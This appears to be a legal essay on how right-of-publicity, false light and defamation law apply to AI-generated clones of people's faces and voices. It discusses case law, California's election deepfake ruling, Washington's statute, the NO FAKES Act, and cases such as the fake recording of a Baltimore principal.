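The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in February 2016 without relying on transformative use. In *Sgt. Jeffrey Sarver v. Nicolas Chartier*, Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain (2016) treated the right of publicity as a content-based law, since a film infringes it only by depicting a particular person. Unless an exception applied, the law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, a test that California's and Hawaii's election deepfake laws later failed.

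O'Scannlain found that the right had survived in advertising cases and in cases like *Zacchini* and *Keller*, in which the defendant had taken the economic value of a performance or public persona that the plaintiff had worked to build. *The Hurt Locker* was not an advertisement, and Sarver had not built a persona to sell. He was a private man who had done his job and said he had never wanted attention, so the state had "no interest in giving Sarver an economic incentive to live his life". The publicity claim failed because no compelling state interest supported it.

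Sarver's claims for harm to his reputation and feelings also failed. He complained that the film portrayed him as a bad father fascinated by death. The court thought that a reasonable viewer would see James as a hero with inner conflicts, and that the portrayal would not highly offend a reasonable person.

Few commentators disputed the outcome of *Sarver*. Rothman (2016), in *Ninth Circuit Tosses Hurt Locker Case*, called it "absolutely correct" but found the court's attempt to distinguish the video-game cases unconvincing. Rebecca Tushnet (2016), in *Sarver v. Chartier, No. 11-56986 (9th Cir. Feb. 17, 2016)*, summed up the opinion as "video games are different." But the Supreme Court had held in 2011 that video games have the same constitutional protection as films. *Sarver* also gives the soldier, who never sought attention, less control over his portrayal than the quarterback whose career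 depended on it.

The court's reasoning in *Sarver* is narrower than its language. It weighed only one justification for the publicity claim, the economic incentive, and dealt with Sarver's dignity under the other torts. Someone whose clone appears to confess to a crime would rely on a different interest, that of not seeming to say things they never said. The court did not decide whether that interest is compelling. Post and Rothman warn that applying the rule on content-based laws literally might eliminate nearly the whole right of publicity, but they doubt that judges will do this to such a well-established tort.

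### Protecting films and books as a class

Other courts generally don't let people use the right of publicity to stop films, books or plays about them, however little the work transforms its subject. Several justices of California's Supreme Court took this view in 1979, when Rudolph Valentino's nephew sued over a television film about the actor. The Second Circuit adopted a similar rule in *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), when the dancer Ginger Rogers objected to Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, about two Italian entertainers who imitated her and Fred Astaire. Under *Rogers*, a publicity claim fails unless the use of the name is unrelated to the work or is a disguised advertisement.

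The best-known example is *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018). The actress Olivia de Havilland sued over *Feud*, a television drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. FX had neither asked nor paid her. The trial judge let the case proceed, partly because the producers had tried to make the portrayal realistic, which the judge took as a sign that it was not transformative. A California appeals court reversed, reasoning that this approach would make every accurate biographical film unlawful. It held that the First Amendment protected *Feud* just as it had protected *The Hurt Locker* in *Sarver*. The court applied *Sarver* even though de Havilland was among the most famous actresses alive, so it did not limit that ruling to private people.

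New York courts have reached much the same position, though more hesitantly. In 2017 an appeals court allowed Christopher Porco, who had murdered his father, to pursue a claim over a television film about the crime. In June 2021 the same court rejected the claim, holding that a docudrama does not violate the state's statute merely because some of it is fiction.

California's courts are still extending this protection. On 20 March 2026 an appeals court ordered the dismissal of *Hara v. Netflix*, a drag performer's suit over a lookalike's brief appearance in an animated series. Ball, Culp and Beldham report in *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California* that the ruling also protects the use of the likeness to market the series. A studio that may depict someone in a work can therefore also show them in its trailer, at least where the likeness is a small part of the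 work.

### What happens to a realistic clone

None of these rules was designed for software that can reproduce a face and voice almost perfectly. Suppose Daniel, a famous film actor, once advertised a painkiller that proved addictive. An independent director makes a satire in which an AI clone of Daniel testifies at an invented Senate hearing and gradually admits that he never read the label. The director wrote every word, and the opening titles state that Daniel took no part. A studio that finds Daniel too expensive casts the same clone as the hero of an action film. Daniel sues both the director and the studio.

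| Approach | What the judge decides | The satire | The action film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative use, judged by the whole work | Whether the work adds significant new expression | Director wins | Uncertain, because the film may sell mainly on Daniel's fame |
| Transformative use, judged by the likeness (*Hart*, *Keller*) | Whether the defendant changed the person | Daniel may well win | Daniel wins |
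| Predominant use (*Doe v. TCI*) | Whether the identity mainly serves to sell the work | Director probably wins, since the film comments on Daniel | Daniel probably wins |
| Films and books as a class (*De Havilland*) | Whether the work is expressive and not a disguised advertisement | Director wins | Studio probably wins |
| Strict scrutiny (*Sarver*) | Whether the defendant took economic value that the person had built up | Director probably wins | Daniel probably wins |

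The satire has trouble under the video-game cases, *Hart* and *Keller*, because a clone is an exact copy by design. The director has changed everything except the face and voice, which are what the judges in those cases examined. That reading also especially favors actors, because any film shows them doing what they are known for. The satire would be safer if the clone were less accurate, or if the director gave Daniel a worm's body like the Winter brothers'. That can't be the right test for political or social criticism. Post and Rothman make the same complaint about photographs, which would hardly ever count as art if they had to transform a likeness. Tushnet (2015) argues in *A Mask That Eats into the Face* that images should have the same protection as a written biography.

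Protecting all films has the opposite defect, because it also protects the studio that replaced Daniel to save his fee. Preminger and Kugler regard this as the main danger for performers. They point out that courts developed the strong protection for expressive works in cases about lookalike actors and crude video-game figures, which could not take a performer's place. They would make First Amendment protection harder to get when a work uses a deepfake, by revising the transformative test and through new legislation. Their concern about substitution is sound, and *Zacchini* supports it. But a stricter standard for every deepfake would also apply to the satire, which takes no work from Daniel.

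Precedents on biographical films may also support clones less than they seem to. Viewers of *Feud* knew they were watching Zeta-Jones. If someone cuts the satire's titles and posts the hearing as leaked footage, viewers may believe that Daniel really testified, and no court in these cases had to protect such a clip. Some legislators have drawn the line at that kind of deception. California's statute on replicas of dead performers exempts documentaries and biographical works, but according to Bigman's *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment*, the exemption does not cover a work that is meant to pass as an authentic recording of the person and does so. Bigman thinks such exceptions probably keep the new replica laws from being unconstitutional as a whole, though judges will still have to decide case by case which clones are protected.

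### The first rulings on AI output

The closest any appeals court has come to weighing a likeness right against free speech in an AI cloning case is the Ninth Circuit's *Kyland Young v. Neocortext, Inc* (2024). NeoCortext makes Reface, an app that puts a user's face onto a celebrity's body in clips from films and television. Clips from the free version carry a watermark, which users can pay to remove. Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, appeared in the app's searchable library. According to the trial court's opinion on FindLaw, he sued on behalf of Californians in the same position, arguing that the watermarked clips were "teasers" for the paid version.

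NeoCortext argued that its clips were transformative as a matter of law. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in December 2024 because Young alleged that the clips showed him in the roles he was known for, just as the games had shown the football players. A jury could therefore find that the company had not transformed his likeness enough. The ruling is preliminary and does not bind later courts.

In a footnote that may matter more, the judges wrote that transformative use, although rooted in the First Amendment, is a separate defence from an ordinary First Amendment challenge, citing *Sarver*. They refused to consider the ordinary challenge because NeoCortext had raised it too late. An AI company that raised it in time could still argue for strict scrutiny. It could more easily defend what users make with the app than the watermarked clips, which look like advertising.

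No ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied these tests to a clone's output. Lovo, which had sold clones of two voice actors, never raised a free-speech defence, so Judge Oetken did not need to choose a test. The newer publicity decisions concern older technology and don't make the law clearer. Tushnet (2026) described an April ruling for the trading-card company Upper Deck against Pixels, an online seller of prints, in a dispute involving Michael Jordan's likeness. The court rejected Pixels's transformative-use defence along with its trademark defence, on the ground that Pixels was using Upper Deck's trademarks as trademarks. Tushnet objected that trademark use had never been part of the transformative test.

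### Post and Rothman: ask what the right protects

Post and Rothman (2020) blame the confusion on the right of publicity itself, which forbids the use of a person's identity but doesn't specify the harm. They want judges to identify which of four interests the plaintiff is defending. *Performance* is a performer's interest in controlling the use of their act, as in Zacchini's case. *Commercial value* is the market worth of a person's identity, which others can damage by causing confusion about an endorsement, overexposing or tarnishing the person, or free-riding on their fame. *Control* is a person's freedom to decide how others use their identity. *Dignity* is a person's interest in being protected from highly offensive uses of their identity, whatever its market value.

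The judge would then consider the kind of speech involved. Post and Rothman distinguish public discourse, such as films, news and social media posts, from commercial speech and from what they call commodities, such as a mug with a face on it. They argue that the Constitution places no limits on claims over commodities and fairly light limits on claims over advertising.

Most likeness claims against public discourse fail, because the state may not give people control over what others say about them, make speakers pay to mention public facts, or stop the public from thinking less of a celebrity. A performance claim survives, but with exceptions modelled on fair use in copyright. A confusion claim survives if the deception about the person's participation or endorsement is explicit or serious. A dignity claim requires proof that the defendant deliberately misled the public in the same way.

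The scheme gives sensible answers for the satire. The film's opening titles keep it from misleading anyone, so Daniel has no claim merely because he dislikes it, even though the copying is literal. If a distributor presents the hearing as real footage, Daniel has a claim for confusion and perhaps one for dignity, and a clever script doesn't excuse the fraud.

Post and Rothman's approach is weakest where it sorts speech into kinds. They admit that no mechanical test can do this and that a judge must decide whether a particular use contributes to public opinion. New York courts reached different results on that question in the cases over Brinkley's poster and the street photograph. Post and Rothman reply that judges already make this decision while appearing only to apply the existing tests, and that they should make it openly.

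The action film is a harder case. If the studio advertises it as starring Daniel, he can sue over the false impression that he took part. If the posters announce that the star is an AI clone, he can rely only on the performance interest. That interest has the strongest constitutional support of the four, because the Supreme Court compared it to copyright, and the studio would have a weak claim to fair use for a film that takes the place of Daniel's own work. But the studio has not copied anything he performed, so he would have to persuade a court that he owns a performance he never gave.

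## Would a likeness claim survive where an election law failed?

When Judge Mendez first blocked AB 2839 in October 2024, he wrote that "privacy torts, copyright infringement, or defamation already provide recourse" to people whose reputations suffer from altered media. He repeated the passage in the final order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in August 2025, and it helped decide the case. Under strict scrutiny, a state may not restrict speech if other laws would serve its purpose while burdening speakers less. Mendez relied on *IMDb.com v. Becerra* (2020), in which the Ninth Circuit rejected a California law that kept actors' ages off a film website. The state wanted to reduce age discrimination, and the judges said it had other laws for that.

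The existence of likeness rights therefore counted against the election law, but a likeness right would not necessarily do better against the same speech. The passage concerns reputations, whereas the legislature passed AB 2839 to protect elections. Mendez did not say that Kamala Harris would have won a privacy or defamation claim over the parody that prompted the law. Copyright would rarely help a candidate, because it protects a recording, not the voice in it, and a broadcaster often owns the recording.

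### How the two kinds of law differ

A likeness claim belongs to the person imitated, or to someone who has acquired rights from them. Mendez called the class of people who could sue under AB 2839 "almost boundless" because it included the government and every recipient of a fake. He cited *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a Supreme Court case about an Ohio law that let anyone file a complaint about a false campaign statement. The justices saw a real risk that political opponents would use it. Mendez suggested that California could let only candidates sue, and only if unprotected false speech had actually harmed them, which would make an election law much more like a tort.

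The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that AB 2839 was already close to a likeness claim. Its brief compared the law to the tort of appropriation, which does not always require a commercial motive. The Restatement covers any use of a likeness for the defendant's own benefit, and a candidate who damages a rival with a fake could win office as a result. EPIC also pointed to a federal statute that bars campaigns from falsely speaking for a rival in a damaging way. Mendez quoted against the state a concession that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly", but that concession was partly about who may sue.

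AB 2839 required that a fake be reasonably likely to hurt a candidate, while an appropriation claim requires that the defendant took someone's identity for an advantage. The appropriation test fits the Ninth Circuit's reading of *United States v. Alvarez* better. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), a case about investigators who lied to get into Idaho farms, that court accepted that a state may punish a lie that causes a legally recognised harm or brings the speaker a material gain. A car dealer who clones a voice gains materially, but someone who fakes a confession out of dislike for the candidate gains much less, unless a political advantage counts.

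The newer likeness statutes have less of this benefit. Washington allows statutory damages, and the NO FAKES Act would set a minimum of $5,000 per work, so a plaintiff could win money without proving any loss.

The likeness right has a clear advantage on viewpoint neutrality because appropriation covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, while AB 2839 punished only damaging ones. The person imitated can still choose whom to sue, so a politician may tolerate an admirer's clone and sue a critic. That private choice does not make the law itself viewpoint-based, but it can silence a critic as effectively as a viewpoint-based law would. Courts therefore have a good reason to protect news and satire against likeness claims.

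AB 2839 required clear and convincing evidence of malice, and EPIC noted that the Ninth Circuit requires the same from a public figure who brings a misappropriation claim over non-commercial speech. The court set out that rule in *Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC* (2001). *Los Angeles Magazine* had used a computer to put Dustin Hoffman's head, from the film *Tootsie*, on the body of a model in a silk gown. A trial judge awarded Hoffman $3 million. The Ninth Circuit reversed because the fashion feature was not an advertisement and Hoffman had not proved that the editors meant readers to think they were seeing his body.

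AB 2839 protected parody only if it carried the prescribed label, while likeness rights generally require no label and leave it to judges to protect parody under the First Amendment. Both let a plaintiff seek damages and an injunction. Mendez objected to AB 2839's injunctions as prior restraints, meaning orders that stop speech before a court has fully decided whether it is unlawful. A candidate who used a likeness right to get a satire taken down before trial would face the same objection.

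### One cloned voice, four recordings

Suppose Ruth is running for mayor, and six weeks before polling day a clone of her voice turns up in four recordings. In the first, a car dealer uses it to praise a car. The second is a comedian's sketch with "PARODY" in its title. In the third, which has no label, she seems to confess to taking a bribe from a builder. The fourth is a recorded phone call telling voters that polling day has moved to Wednesday. The table shows what each kind of law would let Ruth do if a court enforced it as written.

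| Recording | A law like AB 2839 | Common-law likeness right | A statute like Washington's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car advertisement | Probably no claim, because the ad is unlikely to cost her votes | Ruth probably wins if listeners recognise her | Ruth wins |
| Labelled parody | Comedian risks liability, because a title is not the required label | Ruth loses | Ruth probably loses, because few listeners would be fooled |
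| Unlabelled fake confession | Ruth can sue, and so can anyone who received it | Uncertain, and defamation fits better | Ruth has a claim, subject to a free-speech defence |
| False polling date | Depends on whose supporters receive the call | Uncertain for Ruth, and nothing for the misled voters | Ruth has a claim, but the misled voters do not |

The car advertisement is the easiest case for a likeness right. Ruth may still have trouble in California if the advertisement doesn't name her, because the kind of claim Bette Midler won there requires a widely known voice, which a candidate for mayor may not have.

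The fake confession is the hardest case for the common law. New York's statute would not apply, because the recording is not for advertising or trade. Other states have allowed claims over political uses. In *Hinish v. Meier & Frank Co.* (1941), which EPIC cited, Oregon's highest court let a man sue a business that had signed his name to a message urging a veto. But that business had falsely claimed the man's support, while whoever made the confession is attacking Ruth, and her real injury is to her reputation. Defamation law compensates her for that, and it should be easy to prove that the maker knew the recording was false.

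The polling-date call shows the flaw in AB 2839's focus on damage to a candidate. If the caller rings Ruth's supporters, she loses votes and the law applies. If the caller rings her opponent's supporters, she gains, and the law may not apply unless the call is also likely to hurt her reputation. The same number of people could miss the election in either case. A likeness right covers both calls, but only Ruth can use it, and she has little reason to if the call helped her.

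States can ban that call more directly. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court had no doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The narrower ban that Mendez suggested would be such a law.

### Why the court records are hard to compare

Federal judges have blocked several election deepfake laws, while the right of publicity has existed since 1953 without a comparable defeat. Some of that difference is procedural. Nobody had enforced AB 2839 when Mendez ruled on it, so both sides argued largely about hypothetical cases. EPIC objected that this was a poor reason to discard a law that had passed the state Senate 32 to 6 and the Assembly 63 to 8. It wanted Mendez to assess each use of the law separately and remove only the unconstitutional provisions. Mendez instead struck down the whole law because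 California had not used the least restrictive means of protecting its elections.

Likeness rights rarely face that kind of challenge because a speaker who wants to block a law in advance normally has to sue an official who might enforce it, and private people enforce most likeness rights. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), which concerned a Texas abortion law that relied on private lawsuits, the Supreme Court would not let clinics sue the state's attorney general or the judges and clerks who would handle the cases. AB 2839 was easier to challenge because the government could enforce it too.

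Courts usually weigh a likeness right against free speech one lawsuit at a time, so the right survives a defeat like Sergeant Sarver's over *The Hurt Locker*. If judges had tested AB 2839 the same way, Kohls could have won his case while the law's provision on fake confessions stayed in force until someone challenged it.

Likeness claims over political satire also tend to fail. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a mock advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a prominent conservative preacher, described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. Falwell sued, and the trial judge rejected his claim over the use of his name and likeness before the jury deliberated. The jury found no libel because nobody could reasonably take the advertisement as fact, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress, which the Supreme Court overturned in 1988. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert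 (2026) concludes from the case that the First Amendment presumptively protects satire of public figures.

A New York court had reached a similar result twenty years earlier. Pat Paulsen, a television comedian, ran a mock campaign for president in 1968 and sued a company that sold posters with his picture above the words "For President". The judge refused to stop the sales because even a mock candidacy was a matter of public interest.

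Harris would probably have lost a likeness claim against Kohls for much the same reasons. He was commenting on a candidate rather than advertising, and the word "PARODY" in his title would make it hard to prove that he meant to deceive anyone. She might have had a slightly better case against Elon Musk, who reposted the video without that word, but she would still have had to prove that he intended viewers to believe it. The likeness right is safer than AB 2839 largely because it would not have covered the video that led California to act.

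### The doubts about Washington's statute

The Washington statute has the opposite problem. It clearly covers the fake confession because it applies to non-commercial uses, but that also makes it vulnerable. IP & Media Law Updates explains that courts have long let states restrict commercial uses of a likeness in ways they could not restrict news, commentary or political speech. The blog asks whether a news organisation would be liable for illustrating a breaking story with a digital reconstruction, and what would happen to a documentary that used AI to recreate events.

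The statute's central test, whether a depiction is likely to deceive a reasonable person, also resembles AB 2839's. Mendez held that AB 2839 was content-based, partly because it distinguished true depictions from false ones. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Washington, applied strict scrutiny to the right of publicity in Sarver's case. The Washington statute would probably face the same test if applied to a non-commercial depiction.

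The state would have better arguments than California did, because its law covers everyone and every subject, does not single out damaging fakes, and gives the right to sue to the person imitated. It could also cite people's interest in not appearing to say things they never said, which the court in *Sarver* did not weigh.

The challengers could turn the "already provide recourse" argument against Washington. If defamation and the privacy torts are a sufficient answer to deepfakes in California, they may be sufficient in Washington too, and a state that adds a broader right must explain what those torts miss. The statute may also be too broad. A man who posts a convincing video of his brother scoring the winning goal in a cup final has misrepresented his brother's conduct and may well deceive people, but it's hard to name a harm that would justify damages.

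A judge could uphold the law by reading it narrowly. EPIC's brief cites a Ninth Circuit decision that upheld a federal ban on impersonating officials after reading into it a requirement of intent to defraud. A requirement of intent to deceive, like the one in Hoffman's case, would protect the brother's video if he posted it as a joke.

Much may also depend on an exemption that was in the Washington statute before the amendment, for uses connected with political, newsworthy or public matters, including satire. If it applies to forged likenesses, the law is much more likely to survive a legal challenge, but the maker of Ruth's fake confession could try to use the exemption too.

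### What the NO FAKES Act would exempt

The version of the NO FAKES Act that reached the U.S. Senate calendar in June 2026 is meant to solve this problem with a list of exclusions. A news, public affairs or sports report may use a digital replica if the replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it. A documentary, historical or biographical work may depict a person as themselves, even with some fictionalisation, unless it gives the false impression that they took part in an authentic recording. The bill also excludes uses "consistent with the public interest in bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, as well as fleeting uses, and relevant uses in advertisements for any of these works. None of the exclusions covers sexually explicit replicas.

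A further rule protects anyone other than an online service who shares a clone without realising what it is, provided they remove it as soon as feasible after learning that its use is unauthorised. AB 2839, by contrast, let recipients sue people who had only republished a fake, though the recipients still had to prove malice.

Ruth could use the bill against the car dealer and the maker of the fake confession. The parody would be lawful if a court found it to be bona fide satire, with or without its label. Comedians would fare better than under AB 2839 because they would not have to interrupt a joke with a notice, but adding one would not guarantee that they avoid liability.

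The words "bona fide" and "public interest" are ambiguous. They could mean only that the work must really be satire and that satire benefits the public. They could also mean that each joke has to serve the public interest, which would make a judge or jury assess its value, as Missouri's courts did with the mafia boss in *Spawn*. Bigman compared the same wording in the 2025 bill with New York's law on replicas of dead performers, which exempts parody and satire without those conditions and also exempts works of political or newsworthy value. Congress could remove the ambiguity by copying New York's wording.

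Congress would deny the documentary exclusion to a work that creates a false impression of authenticity, but the satire exclusion has no such condition. A comedian could therefore argue that a deadpan sketch remains satire even if some viewers believe it. Someone who passed off a forgery as real and called it satire only after being sued should still fail, because the claim of satire would not be bona fide.

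The list also omits fiction. The bill protects particular kinds of work, whereas in *De Havilland* California's appeals court protected expressive works in general. An audio drama that clones a president's voice for a story about alien contact is not obviously historical, biographical or satirical, so its author would have to rely on the First Amendment itself.

### The objections and the sponsors' reply

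When the Judiciary Committee approved the bill, Mike Lee said the text raised "potentially significant concerns regarding free speech" and might inadvertently chill it, according to Roll Call. Eric Schmitt also noted concerns. Ted Cruz asked whether the bill sufficiently protected parody made with AI, according to the music-industry news service Complete Music Update (2026). Cruz's objection on the Senate floor in September also concerned the AI images President Trump posts.

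In September 2025 Trump shared a video in which a cloned voice of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, insulted his own party while Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, stood beside him in a digitally added sombrero. Few viewers would have thought the whole scene was real, and a court would probably call it satire. But the clone of Schumer's voice was realistic, so liability under the bill would depend on the exclusion for satire, and a defendant with less money than Trump might delete the video rather than defend it in court.

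The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the bill leaves the definition of legitimate criticism, parody and satire on "shaky legal ground". Someone who claims that a parody does not serve the public interest might therefore win.

The EFF is more worried about platforms than about juries. Its coalition letter warns of a "heckler's veto", in which people suppress lawful speech by complaining about it. A platform that receives a complaint has to decide whether a clip is satire. The EFF says the bill imposes penalties of up to $750,000 per work and doesn't protect platforms that decide wrongly.

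The bill's text partly supports this criticism. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a clip is not a digital replica owes only actual damages. This limit does not protect a platform that knows the clip is a replica but reasonably believes it is satire, which is harder to judge. However, $750,000 is the maximum for services that have not made a good-faith effort to meet their obligations. A service that has made that effort owes $25,000 per work or the actual damages and profits, whichever is greater. Even $25,000 is large compared with what one satirical clip earns a platform, so platforms still have an incentive to remove it.

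The bill requires user-upload sites to remove later copies that match the digital fingerprint of a reported clip, but otherwise says that platforms have no general duty to monitor. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) also goes further than the bill's text when it says platforms would essentially have to filter for anything that might be a digital replica. Platforms might still install broader filters out of caution.

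The sponsors answered some of this criticism by adding a way to contest removals. Manatt, a law firm, calls this the most significant change in the 2026 version and notes that earlier drafts gave users no formal way to object. The bill also sets a minimum penalty of $25,000 per notice for people who knowingly misrepresent a clip in a complaint, or who complain without considering in good faith whether an exclusion applies. The EFF replies that these provisions are too weak to deter a malicious complainant.

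During an election, timing matters more than the size of the penalty. Under the NO FAKES Act, if a user objects to a removal, the platform may restore the clip, but only after at least 14 days, and it must keep the clip offline if the complainant sues. If a candidate has a satire removed ten days before a vote, voters will not see it again on that platform before they vote. Election deepfake laws exist partly because a correction may come too late to help the candidate, and restoring a clip could also come too late for the candidate's critics.

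Blackburn told the Senate that the bill would not threaten free speech and called it a tool against online scams that would clearly be illegal offline, according to Raw Story. Coons relied on his consent argument that people should control how others use their voice and likeness. Alex Padilla, one of the senators with reservations, agreed that the updated text was substantially better, including on free expression.

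Blackburn's reply doesn't fully answer Cruz, who was asking about satire, not fraud. Coons has the stronger argument, since control over one's own voice is a real interest that defamation law does not protect. But his argument supports a right against deceptive imitations better than a right against every realistic one. Congress could keep most of the bill's benefits by removing the "public interest" condition and extending the reasonable-belief protection to satire. Otherwise courts would have to protect satirists case by case, which would do little for a comedian who cannot afford a lawyer.

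### Candidates who have gone to court

No candidate appears to have won a likeness claim over an AI clone, and candidates who objected to AI advertisements in the 2026 campaign mainly used other laws. Joseph Chaplik, a Republican running for Congress in Arizona, sued a political action committee for defamation in July. He said its advertisements misstated his voting record and broke the state's laws on AI images (Fischer, 2026, *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC's attack ads*).

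*Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick* (Freemon and Dial, 2026) reported on 22 September that Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic nominee for lieutenant governor, had filed a criminal complaint against Patrick, the incumbent, over two AI attack ads. The report came six weeks before the election, and Texas's deepfake ban applies only in the last 30 days. A likeness right would not have been limited to that period, but Goodwin would have had to overcome the protection for political speech.

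Other disputes reached lawyers in October. Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, reported a cease-and-desist demand sent to Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin. A deepfake advertisement showing the Colorado state senator Cathy Kipp led to a court case that CBS News called precedent-setting in *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026).

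Candidates have practical reasons to avoid likeness claims. In many states these claims cover mainly commercial uses, and courts award damages long after the vote. A defamation suit also lets a candidate tell the public that the fake is a lie, while a likeness claim addresses only the lack of permission.

A likeness right is much better suited to a false endorsement. In 1924 Washington's Supreme Court stopped a political party from using the name of Robert La Follette, who was then running for president, in a way that implied he endorsed it. EPIC cited the case to defend AB 2839, but it is better evidence for the older likeness right. La Follette did not need an election deepfake law to stop the party, which was using his popularity to attract votes much as an advertiser uses a singer's voice to sell cars.

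## How well do likeness rights protect people who are not famous?

Robert La Follette's name was worth taking because voters across the country knew it, but an advertiser would pay nothing for most people's names or voices. Some states give the right of publicity only to people whose identity has commercial value. Most states also limit the right to commercial uses, but the clones that hurt private people are rarely used to sell anything.

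### The price of an unknown face

Pennsylvania's publicity statute protects only a name or likeness with commercial value that the person has built up by investing time, effort and money. Ohio and Indiana also require commercial value. Many other states let anyone sue, but an unknown person whose face appears in an advertisement may have lost only a $50 fee. The claim may therefore be worth bringing only if the statute sets minimum damages.

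| State | Must the identity have commercial value? | Minimum award under the publicity statute |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Yes | None |
| Indiana | Yes | $1,000 |
| Ohio | Yes | $2,500 |
| New York | No | None |
| California | No | $750 |
| Illinois | No | $1,000 |
| Washington | No | $1,500 before the 2026 amendment |
| Hawaii | No | $10,000 |

California's legislature set minimum damages of $750 for ordinary people who suffer distress but have no market loss to prove. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company had printed an expert's name on 14,060 certificates of authenticity without his permission. He asked for $750 for each certificate, more than $10 million, but the appeals court held that he could have only $750 in all. California also makes whichever side loses pay the other's legal fees, so someone with a $750 claim risks a far larger bill.

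Ordinary people have some value to advertisers. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), users sued the company for turning their "likes" into advertisements that showed their names and pictures to their friends. Facebook argued that people who weren't celebrities had to show that their endorsements already had a market value. Judge Lucy Koh let the case go ahead, partly because Facebook's executives had boasted about how much a friend's recommendation was worth. The company settled for $20 million, and users who filed claims received about $15 each.

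A private person has the strongest publicity claim when an AI clone of them appears in an advertisement, at least in states that don't require the person's likeness or voice to have commercial value. But the sum at stake is usually too small to interest a lawyer unless the statute sets high minimum damages or many victims sue together.

### When nobody is selling anything

Criminals have cloned the voices of supposedly kidnapped children to get ransom money from their parents, according to Newsday. A parent who loses money this way has no right in the child's voice. The child does, but the publicity claim fails in most states because the caller hasn't used the voice in an advertisement or a product.

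Privacy torts and defamation law offer little more protection when a caller clones a child's voice to fake a kidnapping. False light requires publicity, which roughly means telling the public at large, and the caller spoke only to the parent. Defamation requires only one listener, but a false claim that a child was kidnapped doesn't harm the child's reputation. The parent has a good claim for fraud, but can pursue it only if someone can find the caller.

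Suppose a fourteen-year-old boy makes a realistic video of a classmate, Mia, mocking a pupil who has died, and posts it in a group chat of thirty people. (Separate laws cover sexual fakes.) A court might not count his own amusement as the "use or benefit" that an appropriation claim requires. Thirty people may be too few for a false light claim unless they pass the video on. If they believe it is real, Mia can sue for defamation, but the boy is unlikely to have any money to pay damages.

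The highest courts of Texas, Florida, Colorado, Minnesota and North Carolina have refused to recognise false light, and New York and Virginia allow only the privacy claims in their statutes, which don't include false light. The Texas court rejected it in *Cain v. Hearst Corp.* (1994), a case brought by a prisoner whom a newspaper had linked to several murders. The court thought that false light mostly duplicated defamation but lacked the limits that protect speakers, such as a short deadline for suing.

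False light and defamation don't overlap completely, as Florida's Supreme Court found in *Jews for Jesus v. Rapp* (2008). A missionary group's newsletter had reported that Edith Rapp, who was Jewish, had accepted Jesus, which she denied. Most people in Florida would not think less of her for converting. The court rejected her false light claim but said she could sue for defamation if the story would harm her in the eyes of a substantial and respectable minority. That rule would also help someone whose clone announces a conversion, but not someone whose clone tells an invented story of grief that nobody would hold against them.

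The remaining claim is for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct and severe distress. Courts apply these requirements strictly. In *Harris v. Jones* (1977), a supervisor at a General Motors plant in Maryland repeatedly mocked a worker's stutter. A jury awarded the worker damages, but he lost them on appeal because the state's highest court found that his distress was not severe enough.

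### The principal's voice

The earlier example of a schoolteacher whose colleague fakes a racist rant closely resembles a case in Maryland. On 17 January 2024 a recording began to circulate in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Baltimore County, seemed to complain about Black students' test results and disparage Jewish people. It reached an Instagram account with hundreds of thousands of followers. Angry callers inundated the school, and police patrolled Eiswert's home because of threats, Newsday reports. Segelbaum and Griffin (2025) report in *'Life will never be the same'* that Eiswert said he was a respected educator one day and then saw his life change forever.

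Eiswert said from the beginning that he believed the recording was fake, but the police took more than three months to say so publicly. In late April 2024 they announced that they had conclusive evidence and charged the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, who had allegedly used the school system's network to reach OpenAI and Microsoft tools, according to Michigan Public (2024). Police said that Darien wanted revenge because the principal had started an investigation into $1,900 of school money paid to Darien's roommate. Eiswert had also told him that the school would not renew his contract.

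Darien originally faced charges of theft, stalking, disturbing school operations and retaliating against a witness. In April 2025 he entered an Alford plea to disturbing school operations, accepting that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him but not admitting guilt. Prosecutors dropped the other charges. They had wanted six months in jail, and the judge gave him four because he had apologised, according to KTVZ.

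The conviction was for disrupting a school, and none of the charges was for copying Eiswert's voice. A bill that would have made it illegal to falsely impersonate people with AI failed in Maryland's 2025 session, although the local prosecutor supported it. Maryland's election deepfake law would not cover such a recording either, because no election was involved.

A publicity claim by Eiswert would probably have failed. In *Lawrence v. A.S. Abell Co.* (1984), Maryland's highest court rejected a claim over a newspaper's use of a photograph of two small children in its own advertising, partly because their likenesses had no commercial or other special value. Eiswert's voice had no market value before the recording, and whoever made the recording wasn't selling anything. His lawyers could have argued that revenge was a "benefit" to Darien, but that argument would stretch the tort of appropriation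 beyond what Maryland's courts have accepted.

False light fits Eiswert's case much better than the right of publicity, which would not protect the voice of someone so little known. Maryland recognises false light, the recording reached a huge audience, and any reasonable person would find the portrayal highly offensive. Defamation fits equally well, but a Maryland appeals court held in *Kapiloff v. Dunn* (1975) that a high-school principal is a public official. Eiswert would therefore have had to prove that a defendant knew the recording was false or was reckless about whether it was, which would be easy against the person who made it and hard against strangers who had reposted it in good faith.

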